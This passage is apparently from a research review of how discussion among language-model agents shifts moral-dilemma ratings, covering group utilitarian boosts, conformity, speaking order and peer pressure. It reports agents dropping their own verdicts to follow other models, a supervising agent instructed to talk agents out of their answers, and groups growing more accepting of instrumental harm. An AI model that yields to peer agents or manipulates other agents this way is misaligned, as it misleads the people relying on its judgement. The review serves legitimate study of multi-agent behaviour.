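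In a second experiment, people's anxiety fell when they discussed the dilemmas. Being in a group may make it less stressful to approve of breaking a moral rule, perhaps because the group shares the responsibility. Keshmirian, whose doctoral thesis covers how groups make moral judgements, also considers the effects of group emotions, deliberation and social motives.

There are at least three reasons why a group might approve of killing one person to save five. Its members might give more weight to the lives saved, give less weight to the rule against killing, or be more willing to act. Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, separated these reasons with a statistical method called the CNI model. They found that human groups made more utilitarian judgements than individuals mainly because groups were more sensitive to consequences. Groups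 and individuals were about equally sensitive to moral rules and equally reluctant to act.

### Direct and indirect harm

Research on utilitarian judgements often uses two kinds of dilemma, which Joshua Greene and colleagues compared in a 2001 brain-imaging study. In a personal dilemma, someone harms a victim directly, such as by pushing them off a bridge. In an impersonal dilemma, they cause the harm at a distance, such as by flipping a switch.

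The poster by Keshmirian and colleagues includes two matched dilemmas in which a patient intends to spread a fatal illness, and the patient's doctor knows this but cannot legally prevent it. The doctor considers poisoning the patient in the personal version, and triggering a hospital override that would kill the patient automatically in the impersonal version. The same people live and die in both, so someone who cared only about consequences would rate the two acts alike.

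### Six models, alone and in discussion

The models were Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ, all released between September 2024 and April 2025. In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote a private argument and rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 meaning neither.

In the group condition, two or three copies of the model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and ended each message with a rating. The prompt set group consensus as the goal and instructed them to adjust their opinion if the arguments warranted it. Afterwards, each copy wrote a private argument and gave a final rating, assuming the others would not see it.

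A private final rating should reduce the pressure to go along with the group. But it differs from the second private judgement in the human study because the agent still has the whole discussion in its prompt. Asking the model again with the discussion removed would be a closer match, but a model without lasting memory would then be back in the solo condition, so this could not test whether the effect wears off over time.

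Keshmirian and colleagues published one discussion in full, between two agents. In the dilemma they discussed, an enemy doctor in an occupied territory demands one of a parent's two children for a fatal experiment, and will take both if the parent refuses to choose. The first agent rated choosing a child at 2. The second gave it a 3, the first moved to 4, and the second moved to 5. After six rounds both were at 6. In the private ratings that followed, the second agent stayed at 6 and the first rose to 7.

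Little of this climb came from new arguments. The first two messages already contained the points about duress and saving at least one child. The main addition was "moral resilience", the idea that the parent's choice preserves some humanity and parental love, which the agents then repeated in nearly the same words. The second agent also wondered several times whether the scores still underestimated the complexity of the case. Complexity is no reason to raise a rating rather than lower it, but neither agent proposed a lower one.

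The dilemma is also unusually easy for a utilitarian. The child the parent hands over would die anyway if the parent refused, so the choice saves one child and causes no additional death. In the hospital case, by contrast, the patient would live if the doctor did nothing.

### What the numbers mean

The average shift was much smaller than the one in the sample discussion. Keshmirian and colleagues estimated it with a regression for ordered ratings, which treats the step from 2 to 3 and the step from 5 to 6 as possibly different in size. The probability of a rating above some level $k$ is

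$$P(\text{rating} > k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\theta_k-\beta G-u}}$$

where $G$ is 1 for a rating after discussion and 0 for a solo rating. The number $\theta_k$ sets how hard it is to get above level $k$, and $u$ allows some dilemmas to get higher ratings than others. The group effect is $\beta$. It multiplies the odds of a rating above any given level by $e^\beta$, so a $\beta$ of 0 would mean no effect.

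The last column below shows the result of applying each estimate to a dilemma that a model alone rated 5 or higher one time in five.

| Comparison | Effect ($\beta$) | Odds of a higher rating | Chance of 5 or more (20% alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dilemmas | 0.31 | ×1.4 | 25% |
| Personal dilemmas | 0.64 | ×1.9 | 32% |
| Impersonal dilemmas | −0.02 | ×1.0 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | ×5.2 | 57% |
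| Qwen3 | 1.23 | ×3.4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | ×2.2 | 36% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | ×2.0 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | ×2.0 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | ×1.8 | 31% |

The overall figure of 0.31 doesn't describe either type of dilemma well, because it is almost exactly halfway between a clear effect in personal dilemmas and none in impersonal ones. In personal dilemmas, the effect was larger in pairs (0.74) than in triads (0.55), so adding a third agent did not generally strengthen it. Keshmirian and colleagues report an exception for GPT-4.1, whose boost appeared only in groups of three or four.

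Odds can make a small change in ratings look large. When the models answered personal dilemmas alone, GPT-4.1 gave an average rating of 2.66 and QwQ gave 3.56. The gap between them was 2.13 in the same type of regression, so one unit of $\beta$ corresponded to about 0.4 points on the rating scale. At that rate, discussion raised GPT-4.1's average by about 0.25 points and Gemma 3's by about 0.7. This rough conversion suggests that the average stayed below 4 for every model, so the typical group still disapproved of the act, though less firmly.

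The conversion also shows that the choice of model mattered more than whether one agent or several made the judgement. The gap between QwQ and GPT-4.1, each working alone, was larger than the boost in any of the six models.

The reported p-values are nearly all below 0.001, but they overstate the strength of the evidence. Ratings from two or three agents that have just talked to each other are not independent, and the regression has no term for which discussion a rating came from. It also assumes that discussion has the same effect in every dilemma. Repeating a few dozen dilemmas many times gives a precise average for those dilemmas but does not show that new ones would give the same result. All six models moved in the same direction, which is better evidence, although three of them are Alibaba models and may share training data.

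Another test suggests that the boost may not be limited to direct harm. Keshmirian and colleagues used dilemmas based on historical events, some about killing and others about lesser sacrifices or the use of resources. Ratings rose in groups for both kinds. The preprint gives a combined effect of 2.12, which would multiply the odds by about eight. The reported standard error of 0.29 implies a test statistic of 7.3, not the 9.23 printed beside it, but the effect is large either way. If groups also approve more of resource trade-offs, the split between personal and impersonal dilemmas cannot fully explain the boost.

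### More impartial, or more accepting of harm?

Someone who readily approves of killing one person to save five may not be utilitarian about anything else, such as giving money to strangers. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2018) argued in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* that trolley-style dilemmas do not measure the altruistic core of utilitarianism, which is equal concern for everyone. They developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure this concern separately from willingness to sacrifice. People rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 7.

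Five of the statements measure impartial beneficence, for example whether people must make large personal sacrifices to help strangers. The other four measure instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt someone as a means to a greater good. The boost in models might be an improvement if it means that groups care more equally about everyone, but it would be a safety concern if it means that they are more willing to hurt people.

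Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models answering alone in *The Greatest Good Benchmark* and found that most of them strongly favoured impartial beneficence and rejected instrumental harm. *Do No Harm*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, likewise found that Llama 3.3 strongly resisted causing harm even when the benefits outweighed the harm.

Keshmirian and colleagues gave the scale to their six models, alone and in groups. The preprint reports a significant pooled rise in impartial beneficence after discussion, but its table, labelled group versus solo, appears to show the opposite.

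| Model | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −0.27 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.15 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.3 | −5.36 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.23 | 1.43 |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 | −0.43 |
| QwQ | −0.77 | 2.61 |

If a positive number means more agreement in groups, acceptance of instrumental harm rose significantly in all five models other than Qwen3. Support for impartial beneficence fell significantly in GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and QwQ and did not rise significantly in any model, so a pooled rise in impartial beneficence would be very surprising.

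The table and the text would agree if the signs in the table were reversed, so that a positive number meant more agreement when a model was alone. The later poster gives some support for this, since it describes GPT-4.1 groups as more oriented towards beneficence, which fits GPT-4.1's −1.15 only if a negative number means a rise. But reversing the signs in the second column would mean that acceptance of instrumental harm fell in five of the six models, even though the same models became more approving of specific harmful acts in the personal dilemmas.

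The two readings therefore lead to opposite answers to the question the scale was meant to settle. The abstract of the final version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, is more cautious. It describes the groups as having "diverse profiles", with reduced sensitivity to norms and enhanced impartiality as examples, and no longer attributes the boost simply to one or the other. But it does not explain which way either column should be read.

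If the table's labels are correct, it suggests a simpler explanation for part of the boost. Marraffini and colleagues' results imply that models tend to start high on impartial beneficence and low on instrumental harm. Discussion could push both towards the middle of the scale, lowering the first and raising the second. Ratings of personal dilemmas also start below the middle, so the same drift would look like a utilitarian boost. Drift cannot explain discussions like the one about the two children, where ratings went well past the midpoint. Comparing dilemmas with different starting ratings would test the explanation, because drift towards the middle should lower ratings that start high.

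### Consequences, norms and inaction

The CNI model instead divides moral choices using three probabilities, which represent sensitivity to consequences ($C$), sensitivity to norms ($N$) and a general preference for inaction ($I$). With probability $C$, a person chooses whatever has the best outcome. If consequences do not decide the choice, the person follows the moral norm with probability $N$. If norms do not decide it either, the person does nothing with probability $I$ and otherwise acts.

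Researchers estimate the three numbers from four kinds of case, which differ in whether acting has the best outcome and whether the norm permits acting. The chance that someone acts in each kind of case is as follows.

| Best outcome | What the norm requires | Chance of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Act | $1-(1-C)(1-N)I$ |
| Act | Do not act | $C+(1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ |
| Do not act | Do not act | $(1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ |
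| Do not act | Act | $(1-C)(1-(1-N)I)$ |

The second row is the sacrificial dilemma, in which killing one person would save several. Responses to this dilemma alone cannot show why a group has become more utilitarian. Suppose individuals have $C=0.3$, $N=0.5$ and $I=0.6$, so that they would approve of acting in 44% of these dilemmas. A group could reach 58% in three different ways.

| Change in the group | Outcome and norm both favour acting | Only outcome favours acting | Neither favours acting | Only norm favours acting |
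|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 44% | 14% | 49% |
| More weight on consequences ($C=0.475$) | 84% | 58% | 11% | 37% |
| No weight on norms ($N=0$) | 58% | 58% | 28% | 28% |
| Less preference for inaction ($I=0.2$) | 93% | 58% | 28% | 63% |

A group that simply favours action approves it more often in all four kinds of case, whereas a group that gives more weight to consequences approves it less often when acting breaks a rule and makes things worse. Rokosz and colleagues used such differences to attribute the utilitarian boost in human groups to greater sensitivity to consequences.

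The evidence on the cause in language models is much weaker. When Keshmirian and colleagues compared ratings in the four kinds of case across all the models, discussion had a significant effect in only one kind, where acting both has the best outcome and respects the norm (0.33, p = 0.045). In the preprint, they interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, as in people.

However, the formula in the first row does not support that conclusion. The chance of acting in that case rises if $C$ goes up, $N$ goes up or $I$ goes down, so any of these changes could explain the rise. That case also involves the least moral conflict. The pooled ratings did not rise significantly in the sacrificial case, which a utilitarian boost should affect most.

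Individual models differed, but their descriptions changed between the preprint and the poster. The preprint describes GPT-4.1 as mostly following moral rules, with exceptions in groups when the benefit is high, while the poster gives it an "impartial utilitarian profile". QwQ's description changes from favouring the best outcome, whether or not that requires action, to favouring action in particular. Llama 3.3 has a strong preference for the best overall outcome in both, but the preprint adds that its groups also became more favourable to the worst outcomes. That remark concerns cases in which, by the preprint's own definition, acting has the best outcome.

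The poster describes Gemma 3 as utilitarian only when actions stay within moral norms, but Gemma 3 had the largest boost in personal dilemmas, where the action breaks a norm. The description may fit its answers to the CNI cases but not explain its answers to the personal dilemmas.

A separate test of action against inaction also showed no common pattern. In the preprint, Qwen2.5 groups became less approving of harmful actions and more approving of harmful omissions. GPT-4.1 groups became much less approving of omissions (−1.92) and barely changed on actions. Qwen3 and QwQ groups became more approving of actions. The estimate, standard error and test statistic are identical for these two models, which is more likely a copying error than a coincidence. There may be several mechanisms, as Keshmirian and colleagues conclude, but these tests do not reliably identify any of them.

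### What happens when the members differ

All the groups described so far were made up of copies of one model. Keshmirian and colleagues also tested groups of different models and compared the results with the ratings models gave alone.

| Members of the group | Effect | Odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Identical models | 0.29 | ×1.3 |
| Different models | −0.30 | ×0.7 |
| Models of different sizes | 1.40 | ×4.1 |

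Combining different models reversed the utilitarian boost, while combining models of different sizes made it much stronger (1.40). Papernotes' *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, a machine-written summary of the research, describes the 1.40 as a shift towards deontology. This conflicts with the poster's table, where 1.40 has the same sign as the boost for identical models. Anyone who wanted to use mixed sizes as a safeguard would need to resolve this conflict first, because if the summary is wrong, mixing sizes would strengthen the boost.

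These figures are also hard to interpret when the models in a group start from different ratings. QwQ's solo ratings are 2.13 higher than GPT-4.1's on the regression scale. If the two discussed a dilemma and GPT-4.1 switched to QwQ's rating, their average would rise by about 1.07, and it would fall by the same amount if QwQ switched instead. Either shift would come from one model following the other, without any general tendency for discussion to favour utilitarian verdicts.

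In the naming game run by Minegishi and colleagues, the models usually settled on the larger model's label. If larger models also have more influence in moral discussions, and the larger model in each pair was the more utilitarian one, this could explain part of the 1.40. A table of each model's ratings alone and in the mixed group would show which models' ratings changed.

Keshmirian and colleagues also told agents how to reason. When they told both members of a pair to reason deontologically, the pair's ratings still became more utilitarian between the first round and the joint result, by 0.38 (p = 0.010). When they told one to reason deontologically and the other to reason as a utilitarian, the ratings became less utilitarian, by 0.32 (p < 0.0001). The researchers suggest that assigning different moral outlooks could undo the shift towards utilitarian judgements in groups.

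The result for opposed pairs is encouraging because it shows that the direction of the change is not fixed. But these figures measure the change since the first round, when the instructions had already affected the ratings, so they do not show that the pair ended up close to where the model would have been on its own. Two deontological agents probably start near the bottom of the scale, where ratings can rise much more than they can fall, while the utilitarian agent in an opposed pair has room to move down.

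The deontological agent may have been more persuasive, or the models may have found its position easier to accept because their solo ratings were low. A third arrangement, with two agents told to reason in a utilitarian way, would help separate these explanations. If their ratings also fell, drift towards the middle would explain the results for both kinds of matching pair.

### Longer reasoning or the search for agreement?

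An agent in a pair has read or written twelve messages about the dilemma by the time it gives its final rating, and an agent in a triad has read or written eighteen. A solo agent writes one argument and gives its rating. The boost could therefore come from thinking for longer rather than from discussion with other agents. This is plausible because the tests of single models showed that written reasoning can change a model's choices even when it works alone.

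Keshmirian and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning alone makes judgements more utilitarian by having one model repeatedly criticise and revise its own reasoning. According to Papernotes, this self-debate produced no significant boost. That counts against length as the only cause, but without an estimate or sample size, the result cannot rule out a smaller effect.

The self-debate control also changed more than the number of agents. The single model looked for faults in its own reasoning, while the two agents in the sample discussion opened nearly every message by praising the other's last one. The single model also had no partner to agree with and no need to reach a consensus. Any of these differences could explain why the control showed no utilitarian boost.

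The request for consensus can explain why the ratings converged, but it can't by itself explain why they rose. Copies of one model start with the same average rating, so if they only compromised, the average would not change. The rise also looks different from the amplification seen in the naming game. The models' solo averages were on the disapproving side of the scale, and discussion weakened that shared leaning, whereas amplifying it would have lowered the ratings.

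Consensus could still matter indirectly. A model trying to agree may look for something to concede, and if it starts by firmly condemning an act, most of the concessions it can make favour the act. The sample discussion fits this account, since each agent treated the other's higher rating as a sign of understanding and answered with one at least as high, so small concessions accumulated in one direction.

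The language of the arguments offers a little more evidence. One automatic classifier labelled 39% of solo arguments and 19% of group arguments as expressing disgust. The share labelled neutral was 37% for solo arguments and 51% for group ones, while the share labelled as fear was 20% and 24%. Keshmirian and colleagues connect these differences with the move towards utilitarian verdicts. A second classifier found approval in 12% of solo arguments and 33% of group ones, but some of that may be approval of the other agent rather than the act.

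Other features associated with utilitarian arguments in people explained little. The ratings were almost unrelated to how concrete or abstract the wording was. Arguments that focused more on harm came with slightly lower ratings, with similarly weak correlations in solo and group answers (−0.19 and −0.16). Discussions also contained fewer hedges and other signs of openness to opposing views than solo arguments, even though the agents were changing their ratings.

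The models' ratings seem to reflect their arguments. Keshmirian and colleagues had 112 people in the United States read about 1% of the arguments and judge how utilitarian each one was. These judgements had a correlation of 0.58 with the models' ratings, which makes it unlikely that the models were raising their ratings without changing their arguments. The readers did not say whether they agreed with the arguments, so the correlation does not show that they shared the models' moral views.

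Two changes to the experiment would separate the remaining explanations. The first is to keep the discussion but remove the sentence that asks for consensus. If the boost disappeared, the instruction was responsible. The second is to show a lone agent several arguments and ratings that copies of the same model had written independently, then ask for its own rating. The agent would have just as much to read, but none of it would have been written in reply to another agent. If the boost appeared only in live discussion, it must come from the exchange itself.

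### Beyond the original six models

Another team's study, *What Counts Underlying LLMs' Moral Dilemma Judgments?* (Wu and Deng, 2025), also suggests that the effects of being observed and of collaborating depend on the model. Qwen-1.5-14B followed moral norms less closely when the prompt involved observation, while collaboration changed how strongly DeepSeek-R1 favoured action. Neither result replicates the utilitarian boost, but both fit the finding that models do not share one mechanism.

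Flint and colleagues did not retest the utilitarian boost, but their experiments on group size suggest that it may not hold in larger groups, since a tendency in a small group can reverse in a larger one. Even in the existing results on personal dilemmas, the boost does not seem to follow a simple rule. On average it was weaker in triads than in pairs, but GPT-4.1 showed a boost only in groups of three or more.

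The six models are also at least 20 months old. Newer models may reason for longer before they answer, or have had more training on moral questions, and either could change both their solo ratings and how they respond to a partner. A new test would need its own solo ratings for each model, because comparing a 2026 group with the 2025 averages would not separate the effect of discussion from differences between models, which were often larger than that effect among the original six.

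## How do speaking order and peer pressure change a moral verdict?

GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict on a moral dilemma once it had given one, but it usually adopted another model's verdict if it saw that first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, found this by running more than 30,000 debates under two sets of rules.

### The two sets of rules

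Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected posts from early 2025 on the Reddit forum they had used in their rewording test, and kept the 1,000 that divided commenters most. They had three models from early 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether the narrator, the other person, both or neither was at fault, or whether more information was needed.

In simultaneous debates, two models each gave a verdict and a short explanation without seeing the other's. If they disagreed, they read each other's answers and replied again. When the models answered in turn, the second could read the first one's verdict before giving its own. Both kinds of debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds. The models were told that the correct verdict mattered most and that they should not switch to a wrong one just to agree.

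The models differed in their first verdicts. The table shows these verdicts from the simultaneous debates, before any model had seen another's answer. The last column comes from separate runs in which each model judged the posts alone.

| Model | Narrator not at fault | Narrator at fault | Both at fault | Narrator not at fault, judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79–85% | 4% | 5–9% | 75–77% |
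| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55–56% | 11–15% | 21% | 51–53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51–52% | 33–35% | 6–7% | 26–27% |

("Not at fault" here means that the other person was to blame. A separate verdict covers cases where nobody was.)

Gemini cleared the narrator about twice as often in the first round of a debate as it did alone, before any other model could influence it. Sachdeva and van Nuenen attribute this to the debate instructions. The two prompts also differed in other ways, including a longer definition of "both at fault" in the solo version, so the prospect of a debate may not be the whole cause. Comparing Gemini's solo verdicts with its final ones would have wrongly attributed this shift to the discussion.

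### Answering at the same time

| Pair | Agreed at once | Never agreed | How often each changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

These rates are shares of all 1,000 dilemmas, but a model could change its verdict only when the pair disagreed. GPT-4.1 disagreed with Claude on 339 dilemmas and changed its verdict on about 31 of them, or 9%. Claude changed its verdict on roughly 80% of the same dilemmas. Against Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict six times.

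The 41.2% for Gemini may be too high. Only 29.0% of its debates with GPT-4.1 went from disagreement to agreement, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen report elsewhere that models of this size rarely changed their verdicts in debates that ended without agreement. Together, these findings would put Gemini's rate nearer 30%, still far above GPT-4.1's.

Some of the changes might have happened without any influence. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five copies of GPT-4o answered exam questions, then reconsidered without seeing each other's answers. On questions where the copies had disagreed, 37% of answers changed. Of the answers that did not change, 29% switched to another copy's answer once the model saw the others' choices. The same rate of change without influence was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus, so it has to be measured for each model. Sachdeva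 and van Nuenen did not measure it. It would matter little for GPT-4.1, which hardly changed, but changes that happen without influence could account for part of the change in Claude and Gemini.

### Answering in turn

When Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement in the first round, compared with 66% when they answered separately. If the two would otherwise have disagreed on about 34% of dilemmas, GPT-4.1 must have followed Claude on about 70% of those. Gemini also agreed with whichever model answered before it about 90% of the time, up from 53%.

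When the order was reversed, so that GPT-4.1 answered first and Claude second, only 40% of debates ended in agreement in the first round. Claude would have agreed about 66% of the time if it had ignored GPT-4.1's verdict, so reading the verdict seems to have pushed Claude away from GPT-4.1's position.

When all three models answered in turn, they ended up agreeing in nearly every debate, but the order could affect the verdict. The models cleared the narrator in over 70% of debates when GPT-4.1 went first and Claude last. That effect disappeared when Claude went second, probably because Gemini then answered after a model that often disagreed with GPT-4.1.

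The first speaker has a similar advantage on factual questions. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, grouped one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one and varied only whether the stronger model spoke first or last. When the stronger model spoke first, it had more influence on the final answer and the group was more accurate, across ten pairings of models and four sets of exam questions. Telling the stronger model to be less agreeable restored some of the influence it lost by speaking last.

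This differs from the position bias in lists of options. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model read a list of views that other agents had written independently, and the later views had more influence. In a live discussion, the first speaker has an advantage because its answer affects what everyone after it writes.

### Separating baseline, inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen used a regression to separate three reasons for giving a verdict: the model tends to give it anyway, has just given it, or has seen others give it. The regression assigns each possible verdict $v$ a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

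$$\text{score}(v) = \theta_{mv} + \phi_{dv} + \alpha_m R_v + \gamma_m^{\text{prev}} n_v^{\text{prev}} + \gamma_m^{\text{within}} n_v^{\text{within}}$$

- $\theta_{mv}$ is the baseline preference of model $m$ for the verdict, such as GPT-4.1's tendency to clear the narrator.
- $\phi_{dv}$ is the effect of the dilemma $d$, since some narrators are plainly in the wrong and every model is likely to notice.
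- $\alpha_m$ is inertia. $R_v$ is 1 if the model gave this verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise.
- $\gamma_m^{\text{prev}}$ is conformity to verdicts from earlier rounds, multiplied by the number of times other agents gave this one.
- $\gamma_m^{\text{within}}$ is conformity to verdicts already given in the current round. It applies only when models answer in turn.

The table shows how much each term multiplies the odds of a verdict. The row for DeepSeek-V3.2 comes from a later set of debates.

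| Model | Own last verdict | Each matching verdict from earlier rounds | Each matching verdict in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | ×8.3 | ×1.3 | ×9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ×4.4 | ×1.5 | ×1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | ×2.8 | ×1.0 | ×5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | ×9.9 | ×0.9 | ×0.5 |

GPT-4.1 has the highest inertia of the three original models and the highest conformity within a round. To see how these combine, suppose a dilemma has only two possible verdicts, "not at fault" and "both at fault", and the first two terms give "not at fault" a lead of 1.5. With no other influence, any of the models would choose "not at fault" 82% of the time.

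If GPT-4.1 answers second and the first model has just answered "both at fault", that verdict gains 2.22. The lead of "not at fault" over "both at fault" falls from 1.5 to 1.5 − 2.22 = −0.72, and GPT-4.1 answers "not at fault" only 33% of the time. If GPT-4.1 has already answered "not at fault" and then sees the opposing verdict, its own verdict gains 2.12 and the opposing one gains only 0.26. The lead grows to 1.5 + 2.12 − 0.26 = 3.36, and GPT-4.1 repeats its verdict 97% of the time.

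| Model | Says "not at fault" after seeing the opposing verdict first | Repeats "not at fault" after seeing the opposing verdict later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33% | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 93% |

The last column is high even for Claude and Gemini, which often changed their verdicts, because the first verdict in this example agrees with the baseline. A model is less likely to keep a first verdict that goes against the baseline. If Claude had started with "both at fault" here, the lead of 1.5 would work against that verdict, and Claude would keep it only 40% of the time. GPT-4.1 would keep the same verdict 59% of the time.

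The regression estimates the dilemma's effect from the same debates, so if GPT-4.1 persuades its partners that a narrator is blameless, the regression can wrongly attribute part of that influence to the story. Sachdeva and van Nuenen added further terms, one of which allowed inertia and conformity to reinforce each other and clearly improved the fit. The exact multipliers are less certain than the ranking, because the added terms made the estimates smaller, especially for Claude's inertia, but GPT-4.1 still had the most inertia and the most conformity within a round.

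### Other instructions and other models

Removing the paragraph about correctness and agreement made no difference to how often models changed their verdicts. Giving correctness and agreement equal weight made all three models change their verdicts more often. GPT-4.1's rate rose the most but remained the lowest. Telling the models to convince their opponent made them change their verdicts less often.

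| Pair | Never agreed, original prompt | Agreement weighted equally | Told to convince the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

The paper concludes from these figures that weighting agreement equally did not increase agreement. That holds for the pair of Claude and Gemini, but failures to agree fell by a third for Claude and GPT-4.1 and by more than half for GPT-4.1 and Gemini.

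A different instruction told the models to emphasise empathy. In debates with Claude, the share of GPT-4.1's messages that appealed to empathy and understanding rose from 26% to 49%, but the models changed their verdicts about as often as before. A model's moral language can therefore change a lot without the model becoming easier to persuade.

The models' explanations became more alike when their verdicts did. Another model labelled each explanation with up to five values, such as honest communication or personal autonomy. In debates between Claude and Gemini that moved from disagreement to agreement, the overlap between their values (the number both used divided by the number at least one used) rose from 0.27 to 0.43. It barely rose in debates that stayed deadlocked. A shared reason may have persuaded one of the models, or that model may have changed its verdict first and then adopted the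 reasons that went with it.

Among open models, DeepSeek-V3.2 cleared the narrator in 91% of first verdicts and had about as much inertia as GPT-4.1. But it tended to move away from a verdict it had just read, so high inertia does not always come with conformity. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict more often than any other model, in up to 45% of dilemmas, yet failed to reach agreement in 28–31% of debates, compared with 8–15% for the 70B version. The 8B model often switched to a verdict its partner did not hold, so a high rate of change is not enough to show conformity.

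### The same moral questions turned around

In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) tested models' moral views with 90 statements about impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, the two parts of utilitarianism described earlier. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, rated each statement from 1 to 7, first alone and then in groups of six that talked for four rounds.

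The researchers also asked every question in a "double-inverted" form. One original statement was that causing extreme pain in an experiment is morally correct if it guarantees a painkiller for millions. The inverted version was that it is morally correct to let the millions suffer instead of causing that pain. The researchers also reversed the rating scale, making 7 mean strong disagreement, so a model with a settled view should give the same number both times.

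Most models' ratings of instrumental harm changed a lot, in some cases crossing the neutral rating of 4. Llama 3.1 8B kept its harm ratings similar but changed its beneficence ratings. Erisken and colleagues suspect that training against harmful answers makes models react to whichever harm comes first in the sentence.

The inversion may also exaggerate the inconsistency, because the two statements are not exact opposites. Someone could believe that neither torturing a few people nor abandoning millions is morally correct. That person would disagree with both statements, choosing 2 on the original scale and 6 on the reversed one, and would appear to have changed sides.

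Groups often differed from single models. Erisken and colleagues compared each model alone with a group of its own copies, in both wordings, and 7 of the 12 comparisons had p-values of 0.05 or less. Most of the differences were small, with an effect size below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest was 0.32, for Llama on the inverted questions. The first agent to speak in each group answered much as a single model did, so any shift came later in the discussion. This comparison was possible because single models received the same prompt as group members, including the statement that they were part of a group.

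For mixed groups, the effect depended heavily on wording. When groups discussed instrumental harm, the effect size relative to the pooled ratings their members gave alone was 0.42 on the original statements and 0.00 on the inverted ones.

### How often do agents cite their peers?

Erisken and colleagues also had a language model label the reason each agent gave for its rating. It used the label "peer pressure" when an agent explicitly changed its position because of the others' opinions.

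| Group | Responses labelled as peer pressure |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% |
| Mixed models | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.2% |

These figures show how often agents mention their peers, which may differ from how much their peers influence them. The count would miss an agent that copied the majority without saying so, and it might include one that credited the group for a view it already held. The prompt also invited agents to adopt a stronger argument if they saw one, and the researchers chose its wording so that most groups would agree after four rounds.

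In another arrangement, the agents could not read one another's messages. A supervising agent spoke to each in turn, summarised what the others had said, and tried to get them to agree on one answer. When the supervisor was told to be truthful, 28.5% of responses were labelled as peer pressure. When it was also told to talk agents out of their first answers, the share rose to 43.9%.

Direct deference to the supervisor remained rare, at 0.3%, and Erisken and colleagues conclude that a misaligned supervisor makes agents rely more on each other. But everything the agents knew about each other came from the supervisor. If it told an agent that the rest of the group had shifted position, the agent would cite its peers even though the pressure came from the supervisor. This could easily happen, since even the truthful supervisor in the published transcript described a "consensus" before all six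 agents had given their first answers.

### One agent against three

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) controlled the pressure more tightly. An agent first rated a moral dilemma from 1 to 7. Three copies of the same model then argued for ratings Wang and Koch had assigned them, and the first agent rated the dilemma again. The researchers varied how many of the three copies sided with the first agent. They tested seven models on 78 dilemmas. They read the probability of each rating directly from the models' scores, because these probabilities can reveal a loss of confidence even when the chosen rating stays the same.

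The table shows how much the probability of the agent's original rating changed, in percentage points.

| Model | All three support it | One supports, two oppose | All three oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +32 | +39 | +25 |
| GPT-4o | +13 | +27 | −15 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | +17 | +31 | −13 |
| Phi-4 | +25 | −9 | −36 |

Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 7B lost confidence as more peers opposed them. The five models that Wang and Koch class as more capable became more confident in their original rating even when two of the three peers opposed it. Some yielded only when all three opposed it. Similarly, people in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, and in later versions, often yielded to a unanimous group but held out if one other person disagreed with the group.

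When all three peers disagreed, the more capable models conformed in 41.5% of trials and the other two in 91.5%. Wang and Koch counted a trial as conformity if the agent's original rating ended up with a probability below 50%, so an agent that moved from 6 to 5 counted as conforming even though it still approved of the act.

The stronger group also includes a large exception to its average. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model and one of the newest tested, lost 38 points under unanimous opposition, about as much as Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5. DeepSeek-V3.2, an older model, gained 22 points. Greater capability may help a model resist a split group, but these results do not show that it helps against a unanimous one.

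### A jury that could not agree

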